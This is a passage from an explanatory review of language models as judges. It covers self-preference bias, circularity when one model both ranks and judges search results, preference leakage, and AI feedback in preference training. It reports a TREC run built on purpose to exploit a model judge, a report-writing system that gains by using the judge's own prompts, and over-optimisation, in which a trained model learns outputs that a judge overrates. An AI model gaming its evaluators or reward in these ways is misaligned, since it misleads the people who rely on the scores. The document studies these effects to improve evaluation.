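Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, changed the judge's internal calculations instead. They compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, in biased and unbiased judgments. From the difference they built a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that a program adds to the activations while the model judges. They also built vectors by optimisation. As alternatives, they tried a reminder about the bias in the prompt and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The only judge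 was Llama-3.1-8B, comparing its news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three outside models decided which were better. The table shows how often each method changed the judge's choice, using the steering vectors built without authorship labels:

| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
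| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering, average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised | 97% | 47% | 50% |

Steering corrected nearly all the unjustified choices, but the average-difference vector mostly pushed the judge away from its own summaries, regardless of their quality. In the 100-question example, the judge made 16 unjustified and 54 justified choices of its own answer, and 24 justified choices of the other answer. At these rates, that vector would correct about 16 verdicts and make about 52 correct ones wrong. DPO would correct about eight and make about eight wrong. A remedy can therefore lower a judge's win rate for its own answers without making its verdicts more accurate.

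A panel of models from different families is a safer choice. In a majority vote of five, one biased judge changes the result only when the other four are evenly split. Pombal and colleagues found that such a panel had less self-preference than its members and was at least as accurate, although some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families, so adding weak models for variety may help little. If the panel leaves out each model when judging that model's answers, the strictest judge lowers every system's score except its own.

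Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that developers who have some human ratings can estimate the bias and subtract it. As with position bias, the estimate has to come from material similar to what the model will judge, since most of the models they tested favoured their own writing more on open questions than on summaries.

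## What happens when the model that judges search results also ranks them?

A search system that ranks passages with the same model that later judges them gets a higher score than its results deserve, a problem researchers call circularity. The results often improve, because language models rank well, but the judge's labels overstate the improvement and can put the best systems in the wrong order.

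### One prompt, two uses

A judge and a reranker both predict how relevant a passage is to a query. The only difference is that a judging program stores the predicted grade as a label, while a reranking program sorts the passages by grade and leaves ties in their earlier order. The UMBRELA prompt can be used for both without changes.

Suppose someone searches for "can you freeze cooked rice", and a search engine returns five passages in the order D, E, C, B, A. An assessor and a model grade them as follows:

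| Passage | Content | Assessor's label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says yes and explains how to cool, pack and reheat the rice | 3 | 2 |
| B | Says yes briefly, in an article about leftovers | 2 | 3 |
| C | Explains how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge | 1 | 0 |
| D | Repeats the question several times and sells freezer boxes | 0 | 3 |
| E | Discusses freezing cooked pasta | 0 | 1 |

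Sorting by the model's labels gives D, B, A, E, C. The scores are nDCG@5:

| Order | Score with the assessor's labels | Score with the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original (D, E, C, B, A) | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Sorted by the model's labels (D, B, A, E, C) | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Sorted by the assessor's labels (A, B, C, D, E) | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The model's reranking improves the results, raising the score under the assessor's labels from 0.53 to 0.66. Under the model's own labels, however, the new order gets a perfect score, and the order the assessor would choose scores lowest, below the search engine's original order. A developer who had only the model's labels would keep the model's order and reject the assessor's better one.

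*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) compares using the same model to rank and judge search results to treating the top ten results of the word-matching formula BM25 as the relevant documents. BM25 would score perfectly, but nobody would conclude that it was a perfect search engine. A current language model labels passages much better than BM25 would, so the error is smaller but easier to overlook.

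### A run assembled from model judgments

The TREC 2024 run that came 5th under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under the assessors' was the work of a team at the University of Waterloo, which wanted to show that a participant could exploit a model judge. Clarke and Dietz describe how the team made it:

1. The team merged the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, some by neural rankers and some by older methods.
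2. GPT-4o graded every passage in this pool.
3. GPT-4o then compared the passages with the highest grades in pairs.
4. A program ordered the passages by the results of the comparisons, then by grade, and used the preliminary rankings to break the remaining ties.

UMBRELA also used GPT-4o, but the team had graded the passages with a different prompt, from Faggioli and colleagues' 2023 pilot. Keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret would therefore not have stopped the run from placing so high.

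The same team entered a second, more ordinary run, which used a model to rerank the organisers' baseline ranking with a prompt by Arabzadeh and Clarke. This moved the baseline from 9th to 4th place under the assessors' labels and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA's. Both sets of labels showed an improvement, so including model judgments does not always give a run an undeserved place. The two runs differ in their passages, their prompts and the use of pairwise comparisons, and it isn't clear which of these made the first one so misleading.

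### Reranking every run with the judge

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if everyone used the judge as a ranker. They took the runs that teams submitted to TREC 2024, sorted the passages in each by the track's own UMBRELA labels, and scored the new runs with both those labels and the human assessors' labels.

| Runs compared | Tau, as submitted | Tau, after reranking | Swapped pairs, after reranking |
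|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 | About 330 of 1,770 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 53 of 190 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 27 of 105 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 | 14 of 45 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 | 7 of 10 |

Under UMBRELA's labels, twelve of the reranked runs had an nDCG above 0.95. They fell short of 1.00 only because reranking cannot add relevant passages that a run failed to retrieve. Under the assessors' labels, the same twelve runs scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Someone using only UMBRELA's labels could conclude that these systems have almost no room to improve, even though their scores under the assessors' labels are more than 0.25 below perfect.

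The reranking also consistently raised the runs' scores under the assessors' labels, so a developer who adds UMBRELA to a search engine is likely to give users better results. TREC's rules allow this because the method is fully automatic. But the developer can't then use UMBRELA to measure the improvement or to find out whether another system is better.

The simulation is an extreme case, because every run was reranked with the same labels later used to score it. In practice, developers would use similar models and prompts, and their labels would differ somewhat from the judge's. Reranking also makes the runs more alike, since they then differ only in which passages they retrieved and how they order passages with equal grades. The assessors' scores for the twelve runs lie within 0.04 of each other, so people might also disagree about their order, and the study can't separate the effect of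 this similarity from that of circularity.

The result for the top five is the most striking but also the weakest evidence, because five systems form only ten pairs. Two random orders of five systems disagree on seven or more of those pairs about a quarter of the time. Among the top 20, tau was already low before the reranking and fell only a little. The inflated scores and the drop from 0.85 to 0.63 among the top 60 are better evidence of harm.

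### A judge and rankers from different models

Developers may rank with one model and judge with another. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) tested whether Google's Gemini models also favour rankings by other language models. The test used 97 queries from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. For each query, BM25 retrieved 100 passages, and several language models reranked them. The researchers also made "oracle" rankings by sorting the same passages by the assessors' labels, then made some of these worse by swapping good passages with bad ones.

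The table gives the nDCG@10 of some of these rankings on the 2019 queries:

| Ranking | Assessors' labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| RankT5, 3 billion parameters | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 |
| FLAN-UL2, 20 billion | 0.734 | 0.928 | +0.194 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |
| Oracle, first and last passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | +0.033 |

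Both oracles beat every ranker built from a language model when scored with the assessors' labels, but lose to all of them when scored with Gemini's. Balog and colleagues conclude that model judges have a substantial bias towards such rankers.

Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. Gemini's labels raised the score of BM25, which contains no language model, by about as much as the language models' scores, and the same is true of the 2020 queries. BM25 had more room to rise, so this doesn't rule out a bias, but the oracles stand out most in the table. An oracle follows one set of human labels exactly, including the mistakes, so some of the reversal may come from ordinary disagreement about relevance.

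More worryingly, the choice of judge affected the comparison between two of the language models. On the 2020 queries, FLAN-UL2 scored 0.718 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.699 with the assessors' labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, FLAN-UL2 scored 0.917 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.933, and this difference was significant. On the 2019 queries, too, the Gemini ranker's lead was significant only with the Gemini judge's labels. A developer who relied on that judge would have concluded that the Gemini ranker was better, which the assessors' labels did not support.

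This is a different problem from a model's preference for its own writing, because the rankers only order existing web passages. Balog and colleagues also tested for that kind of preference by having Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the rewritten versions higher than the originals.

### Rerankers that judge each other

A reranker that judges its own ranking is almost guaranteed a high score. For example, monoT5 ranks passages by the same probability it uses to label them as relevant or irrelevant. Every passage it labels relevant therefore ranks above every passage it labels irrelevant, and no other order of the same passages can score higher by those labels.

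Meng and colleagues had their reranker judges score nine systems: BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each of the eight rerankers. As expected, each judge tended to rate its own ranking highest. It also tended to rate rerankers from its own family next, although the scoring method does not guarantee this. The 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA judge rated itself first and the 13-billion version second, while the 13-billion judge reversed that order.

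The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges also favored each other's families, rating them second. They rated Rank1, which reasons before it answers, much lower, in some cases close to BM25. By the assessors' labels, however, Rank1 was closer to RankLLaMA than to BM25 on the 2019 queries. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages are near the top, was 0.457 for the smaller RankLLaMA, 0.402 for the smallest Rank1 and 0.248 for BM25. Rank1 may be better than its score suggests, because assessors had judged only 85% of its top ten passages, compared with 96% of RankLLaMA's, and unjudged passages count as irrelevant.

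RankLLaMA is built on a model from Meta and monoT5 on one from Google, but both were trained to rank on the same collection of search queries, so a judge from another company is not necessarily independent of the system it scores. Rank1 was also trained on queries from that collection, but its training included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which may be why its rankings resemble those of the other two less.

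### What answer-writing systems gain from knowing the test

Systems that write reports can also build parts of the evaluation into their work. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) made such a system, Crucible, to measure how much a system gains by doing this. Crucible first writes its own nuggets as questions and answers. It then searches for documents, extracts sentences that answer the questions, and joins them into a report with citations.

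The researchers tested Crucible on 19 report requests from a TREC 2024 pilot. Assessors had read the relevant documents and written 10 to 20 nuggets for most requests without help from a model. Crucible wrote its reports with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the same model then judged which nuggets each report covered and whether the cited documents supported the report's sentences.

In one experiment, Crucible had access to the judge's prompts. It ran the judge's citation check on its own sentences and discarded those that failed. The share of citations that the judge accepted rose from 90% to 97% in short reports and from 81% to 93% in long ones. In another experiment, Crucible used the assessors' nuggets instead of its own. The share of nuggets that the judge counted as covered rose by between 42% and 65%, but citation support did not improve, so access to the nuggets helped only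 with the part of the test that used them.

A careful writer would discard unsupported sentences anyway, so some of the first gain is probably real. The researchers compared two reports on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one by the basic system and one by a version that knew both the prompts and the nuggets. They could not agree on which contained more relevant facts, though one researcher trusted the second report's citations more. Two reports are too few to settle the question.

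Results from TREC 2025 suggest that a judge's check becomes less useful for comparing systems once the systems use it themselves. In one track with an automatic judge, filtering the citations raised the support score from 0.83 to 0.99. The filtered versions of the system all scored between 0.97 and 0.99, which gives a developer little help in choosing between them. In another track, where people checked the citations, versions differed much more, scoring 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so this is only a rough comparison.

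The experiment with leaked nuggets shows the most that a system could gain by guessing them all. Crucible guessed some without help. For the Roundup request, it generated a question about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay Dewayne Johnson, and an assessor had written the same question. Dietz and colleagues see such guesses as the most serious threat to this kind of evaluation. That seems too pessimistic when people have written the nuggets independently, because a report is better if it answers the questions an assessor would ask. But if a model wrote the nuggets, a system that uses a similar model can produce much the same list, and its high score is then partly due to the two models generating the same questions.

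### Requests drafted by models at TREC 2025

At TREC 2025, models also helped write the test for the track on retrieval-augmented generation, because writing its long requests by hand would have taken too much work. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an automated process that turned groups of related search queries into requests. For example, "Are professional athletes overpaid?" and "How does professional sports influence culture?" contributed to the request about sport and society. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, drafted a list of up to ten sub-questions for each request, and the larger GPT-4.1 rewrote the list to remove overlaps. People then reviewed each request with its list and corrected the list where necessary.

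Assessors count these sub-questions when they label a passage, so the models' output affects human labels too. A participant could give GPT-4.1 the request, get a similar list back, and search for passages that cover as much of it as possible. GPT-4.1 was also one of the track's model judges. Another judge, Qwen3, belongs to the same family as the reranker used for the organisers' baseline ranking.

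The human review provides some protection. A reviewer can easily delete a sub-question that no searcher would care about, but may not notice when one that many searchers would care about is missing. Some of the agreement between models and assessors in 2025 may therefore come from using the same list, rather than from similar judgments of what the searcher needs.

### Why a tested judge can stop working

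Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that good test results for model judges will eventually make those judges less reliable. The argument has five steps:

1. Researchers test a judge on existing systems, few of which use anything like it, and find that it ranks them much as assessors do.
2. Developers see that the judge recognises relevant passages and build it into their systems, as a reranker, a filter for training data or a source of training labels.
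3. The systems improve, and human judgments confirm this.
4. The judge now has to score systems that already use its predictions, although researchers tested it on systems that did not.
5. Developers who still trust its scores choose worse systems over better ones.

This sequence can occur without anyone cheating. The developers in the second step are right to use a tool that improves their results, and they may not know which judge will later score them.

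The evidence for the steps varies. Clarke and Dietz's simulation supports the third and fourth, and they note that few of the systems in the original TREC 2024 comparison used a model judge as a component. Signs of the second step already exist outside TREC. Balog and colleagues point out that Microsoft uses model judges to measure Bing's quality and also retrains parts of Bing on model labels. The fifth step is a prediction, and Dietz gives no example of a company that adopted a worse search system for this reason.

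People who use a model as a judge could try to stay ahead of developers by hiding the prompt or combining several models. Dietz thinks this will not work for long, because developers can combine several models too. Human judgment cannot become a component of a search system in the same way, although developers have trained search systems on human labels and clicks for years. But a system that adapts to people's choices moves towards what its users want. Participants can also have a public model grade the test passages before they submit a run, which they cannot ask human assessors to do.

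Dietz proposes keeping model judges but checking them against new human judgments of current systems in every evaluation cycle, because a good result on older systems shows only that a judge works on systems of that kind.

### Smaller rankers and steady agreement

A model judge can favour rankers smaller than itself. This weakens one defence of model judges, which is that they are usually larger than the rankers they score because rankers have to answer searches in real time. Most of the rankers in Balog and colleagues' test had only 3 to 20 billion parameters, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro scored them above the order that the assessors' labels gave. A small ranker may also have learned from a large model, as Rank1 did from DeepSeek-R1, and one trained on the judge's own labels can repeat the judge's mistakes. Rankers at TREC can also be larger, because participants don't have to answer searches in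 real time. The organisers' baseline in 2025 used a reranker with 32 billion parameters.

The stronger defence is that agreement has stayed high on the systems that teams actually submit. Upadhyay and colleagues, who introduced UMBRELA, reported close agreement on five years of the Deep Learning track. Meng and colleagues reduced the same UMBRELA labels to relevant and not relevant, then calculated tau between the resulting rankings and the assessors' rankings. They did this for mean average precision over the top 100 passages and for mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on how high the first relevant passage appears.

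| Year | Runs | Tau, mean average precision | Tau, mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 2020 | 59 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 2021 | 63 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 2022 | 60 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 2023 | 35 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Agreement on the first measure fell every year, as we would expect from Dietz's argument if systems were becoming more like the judge. But the second measure shows no steady decline, and the track switched to a much larger set of passages in 2021, so the trend is weak evidence. Tau was also around 0.9 on the submitted runs of 2024 and 2025. The harm Dietz expects has not yet shown up in the overall rankings at TREC. It could still be present despite a high overall tau, because one or two systems that closely match the judge would barely change tau, even if they took first place.

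Agreement also depends on the measure in more specialised collections. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese, found that model labels were too generous but still adequate for comparing systems by nDCG@10 or mean reciprocal rank, though not by precision@10 or recall@10. The study suggests that model labels may offer a stable baseline when there is money for only one human assessor.

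Circularity does not arise if the search system contains no language model. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues describe such a case at the design company Canva, which needs to test searches of private files that its developers are not allowed to read. A language model invents a file, some similar files, and a query that a user might type to find the first one. The correct result is therefore known in advance, so nobody has to label anything. Canva bases the invented files and queries on anonymous statistics about real ones, and later tests promising changes on real users. As long as the user tests agree with the earlier tests, it sees no need for human judges in the first stage. If Canva later added a language model to its search system, it would have to check whether the invented queries were easier for that model than real ones.

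## Can model preferences replace human ones in training for helpfulness?

Human raters found assistants trained on a model's preferences about as helpful as those trained on human preferences, or slightly less so. These tests used small models from 2023. Much of the other evidence comes from model judges, which are a poor check when the same model, or a closely related model, also supplied the training signal.

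### From two answers to a reward

Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already trained to imitate example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. It then works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A labeller picks the better one. With AI feedback, the labeller is a language model.
3. The developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, to these choices.
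4. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In step 3, the developer adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the request, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the other answer and r the reward. The function σ turns a difference in reward into a chance of winning, as the Bradley–Terry model does with a difference in quality. If both answers have the same reward, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer's reward is 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 points lower, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly change it most.

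Step 4 needs a brake, because the reward model has learned only from answers like those the labeller compared. The algorithm therefore maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A larger β keeps the two sets of probabilities closer together.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. Its loss on each pair is

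loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)])

π is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability that the starting model gives to it. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other one. Both methods aim at the same objective, so the labeller's tastes affect the result either way.

### How a mild taste becomes a habit

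Suppose someone asks how long to soak dried chickpeas. Answer A is "Overnight, or about eight to twelve hours." Answer B adds a closing sentence that offers more help. The extra sentence is no use to this person, but the labeller prefers B with probability 0.7. The loss on this pair is smallest when B's reward exceeds A's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The reward model learns little from one pair, because B could have won for many reasons. But if the labeller shows the same preference across thousands of requests about different things, the closing sentence is what the winning answers have in common. The reward model then adds about 0.85 to the score of any answer that has one.

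The training objective turns this into behaviour. Its best solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model adds such a sentence to 20% of its answers, and the labeller prefers answers with the sentence 70% of the time when they are otherwise equally good. The trained model would add it to 58% of its answers with β at 0.5, and to 99.9% with β at 0.1.

Random errors do much less harm, as in tests of search systems. If a program flipped a quarter of the labels at random, B would win 60% of the time instead of 70%. Its lead in reward would shrink from 0.85 to 0.41, but good answers would still get higher rewards than bad ones.

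Human labellers also have tastes of this kind. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant trained on their choices often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after an objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

### Agreement on chatbot answers

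The best-known evidence that a model can stand in for human labellers comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 questions with a follow-up each, collected answers from six chatbots, and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers in pairs. For the first question in each conversation, agreement was as follows:

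| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The usually quoted figure of over 80% agreement excludes ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order of the answers, which leaves about 64% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. With or without the excluded cases, GPT-4 agreed with a person slightly more often than another person did.

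GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for pairs of chatbots of similar ability to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The lower figure is the better guide for preference training, where both answers usually come from the same model. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for developing such training methods, model annotators agreed with the majority of three crowd workers on 65% of pairs, and a further crowd worker agreed with that majority on 66%. A model's label was thus about as good as one person's, but neither was very reliable.

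GPT-4 was also weak at grading mathematics. In Zheng and colleagues' test, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on some problems it could solve itself. When it first solved each problem separately and then had its own solution in the prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in only 3 of 20. In training, a labeller that accepted wrong answers this way would reward those that look convincing.

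### Harmlessness labels and helpfulness labels

*Constitutional AI* was an early demonstration of training on a model's preferences, but these replaced human labels only for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues wrote roughly ten principles for the assistant to follow. The assistant criticised and revised its own replies to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. This model then wrote pairs of replies, and a language model chose the better one in each pair according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a single reward model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness.

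Crowd workers rated the resulting assistant at least as harmless as assistants trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers had told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the older assistants had learned from people who rewarded evasion.

The experiment therefore included a human check, but did not test whether a model can judge helpfulness. A few written principles may also cover harm better than helpfulness, which depends more on what each person needs.

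### Two comparisons rated by people

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of feedback directly. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. One copy learned from existing human preferences and another from the preferences of the largest PaLM 2. The labeller first wrote down its reasoning for most tasks and judged each pair in both orders. Its probabilities, averaged over the orders, became the labels. Human raters then ranked the results:

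| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Dialogue | Dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback beats the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback beats the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The equal-length columns give the win rates that a regression predicts for answers of the same length. For summaries, correcting for length removes more than half of the lead over the starting model with both kinds of feedback. None of the uncorrected differences between human and AI feedback was statistically significant, but the whole study had only about 2,000 rated examples, so it could have missed a real difference of a few points. On harmless dialogue, AI feedback did clearly better. Raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained on AI feedback, against 76% from the one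 trained on human feedback.

The AI labels were worse than the human ones. They matched human preferences on 78% of summary pairs, excluding pairs on which the human labeller was unsure, and on at most 69% of dialogue pairs. Reward models trained on AI labels also predicted new human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels. For dialogue, their accuracy was 68%, compared with 76% for models trained on human labels. Part of this gap probably reflects habits of the particular people who labelled the data, and learning those habits would not necessarily please other raters.

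Even a poor labeller produced much of the gain. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people only 63% of the time, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped. Raters still preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model in 68% of comparisons, or 59% at equal length. Averaging over both orders and many pairs cancels much of this bias and noise.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) similarly reports that feedback from a labeller with only 125 million parameters roughly matched or even beat human feedback, and in some cases beat GPT-4's. But GPT-4 did at least part of the judging. The labeller's size also hardly mattered, which could also mean that the evaluation was too coarse to detect differences.

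*AlpacaFarm* reports less favourable results for AI feedback. It fine-tuned a small Llama model to follow instructions, then trained it further on preference labels from either GPT-4 or humans. Crowd workers compared each version's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The fine-tuned model won 44% of comparisons, the version trained on GPT-4's labels 50%, and the version trained on human labels 55%. GPT-4's labels produced a little over half the improvement that human labels did.

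This study gave human feedback an advantage, though. The researchers had selected 16 crowd workers who agreed with them on at least 70% of test questions, and this pool seems to have provided both the training labels and the final ratings, so the model trained on human labels could learn its raters' tastes. Lee and colleagues avoided this by training on preferences that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier. Neither study tested a current model, or the long and technical tasks where people might struggle to tell which answer is better.

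### A stronger teacher

Some of the apparent benefit of AI feedback may have come from comparing it with a weak alternative. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) point out that developers often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on GPT-4's preferences. The second step improved the model, but perhaps only because GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5.

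In tests on several open models, feedback from GPT-4 raised most models' win rates by more than ten percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no preference training, did as well or better. When models had already been fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers, GPT-4's feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

The reason may be that a labeller can only choose among the answers it is shown. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, the student's answers were mostly around the 40th percentile of quality and the teacher's around the 80th. Preference training improved the student, but copying the teacher improved it more, because the student hardly ever produced an answer as good as the teacher's for the labeller to pick.

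Sharma and colleagues did not have people check their results. The model that gave the feedback also did the final scoring, with the same prompt. They argue that this should have favoured AI feedback and so makes its poor results more surprising. But the evaluator may also give higher scores to answers in its own style, which a model picks up by copying the evaluator's answers.

The objection matters most to developers who can copy a better model, which a laboratory training its strongest model can't do. It also doesn't affect Lee and colleagues' main comparison, because human and AI feedback started from the same model there. But copying the largest PaLM 2's summaries might have worked better than either kind of feedback.

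### Models that reward themselves

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model for helpful dialogue without a separate reward model. Instead, a labeller model rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and they computed the reward from the probabilities it gave all ten scores. The labeller was an exact copy of the starting model, so a stronger teacher can't explain any improvement. Human raters preferred the trained model to the starting one in 66% of comparisons.

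In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated the process. For three rounds, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters wrote answers, judged its own answers and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. It then ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. That benchmark uses GPT-4 as its judge, so the ranking doesn't show that people preferred the answers. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became better at judging as it trained, which matters because each round depends on the previous round's judgments.

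*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer. In this case, the effect of each round is easy to calculate. With β at 1, the best solution of the training objective squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%:

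| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured answer | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Other answer | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The model becomes more reliable without learning anything new if its favoured answer is right, but it becomes confidently wrong if that answer is wrong, and the mistake can't be detected from its own reward. Prompting a model to judge its answers can draw on more of its knowledge than this simple reward does, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes both when writing and when judging.

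Later methods try to improve the judge or give it easier questions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that feedback quality is limited if the judge stops improving. In one remedy, called meta-rewarding, the model also judges its own judgments and trains on the results. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) first trains the model on selected examples of judging single reasoning steps. The model then compares steps of its own reasoning, which may be easier to check than whole answers. But a model that judges its own judging still relies on the same knowledge, so these methods need an outside check as much as the original does.

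### Preference leakage

Circularity can also arise when one model writes the training data and the same model, or a related one, judges the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 requests. They fine-tuned copies of a small model, the students, on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using the two models that had written each pair's training data as judges.

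Their measure compares how the two judges rate the same student. If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and AVGᵢ is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, then

leakage for student i = (WR(i, i) − AVGᵢ) / AVGᵢ

The leakage score is averaged over the two students. Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges, so the leakage score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%.

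With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Results were similar with a Qwen student. Both pairs with a high score include Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that differ from Gemini's. Without human ratings of the students' answers, the score can't show which judge was wrong.

The researchers then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

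| Relation | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models of the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The student's training method also made a large difference. The score was 23.6% after fine-tuning on the related model's answers, but only 5.2% after DPO on its preferences. A preference only selects between two answers the student has already written, so it transmits less than copied answers, which carry a whole style. AI feedback seems to leak less than AI-written examples, although this comparison used only one pair of judges.

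It also suggests a problem with Sharma and colleagues' comparison. They fine-tuned some models on GPT-4's answers, trained others on its preferences, and had GPT-4 judge both. If leakage favours models trained on the judge's answers this much more than models trained on its preferences, it may explain part of the first group's success. Measuring how much would require human ratings.

Style seems to explain a good deal of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges recognised their students' answers no better than chance, yet a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a text is therefore a poor test for leakage.

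One part of the study did use human labels. Li and colleagues collected comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output or otherwise related to GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but a warning in the prompt did not help.

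### When the judge's score keeps rising

During training, models can learn to produce outputs that a judge rates more highly than they deserve. This matters more as training pushes harder for a high score, because the best-scoring answers increasingly include ones the judge has overrated. Researchers call the resulting decline in real quality over-optimisation.

*AlpacaFarm* shows how a model judge can hide overoptimisation. The paper trained models on human preferences and had people rate them after different amounts of optimisation. The win rate rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the ratings, no decline appeared, so a developer relying on GPT-4 would have kept training.

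The GPT-4 experiment also ranked the methods differently from the human experiment. Best-of-n sampling draws many answers (here 1,024) and returns the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged it much better than reinforcement learning, but in the human experiment it won 51% of its comparisons, while reinforcement learning won 55%.

The two experiments differed in their training labels as well as their raters, so they don't prove that people would have seen a decline in the models trained on GPT-4's labels. Those labels were much less variable than the crowd workers', and cleaner labels may have produced a reward model that can be optimised further before quality declines. The researchers think this variability is part of the explanation. When they used 13 model annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, the decline returned, even though models did all the rating.

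A reward model also becomes less reliable as training goes on, because the new answers look less and less like the ones it learned from. Lee and colleagues' direct ratings avoid this problem by having the original labeller rate each new answer. People preferred summaries from the model trained this way to those from a model trained with a reward model in 60% of comparisons, or 56% at equal length. But direct ratings can't correct the labeller's preferences, and any mistakes it makes affect training directly.

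### Rubrics as rewards

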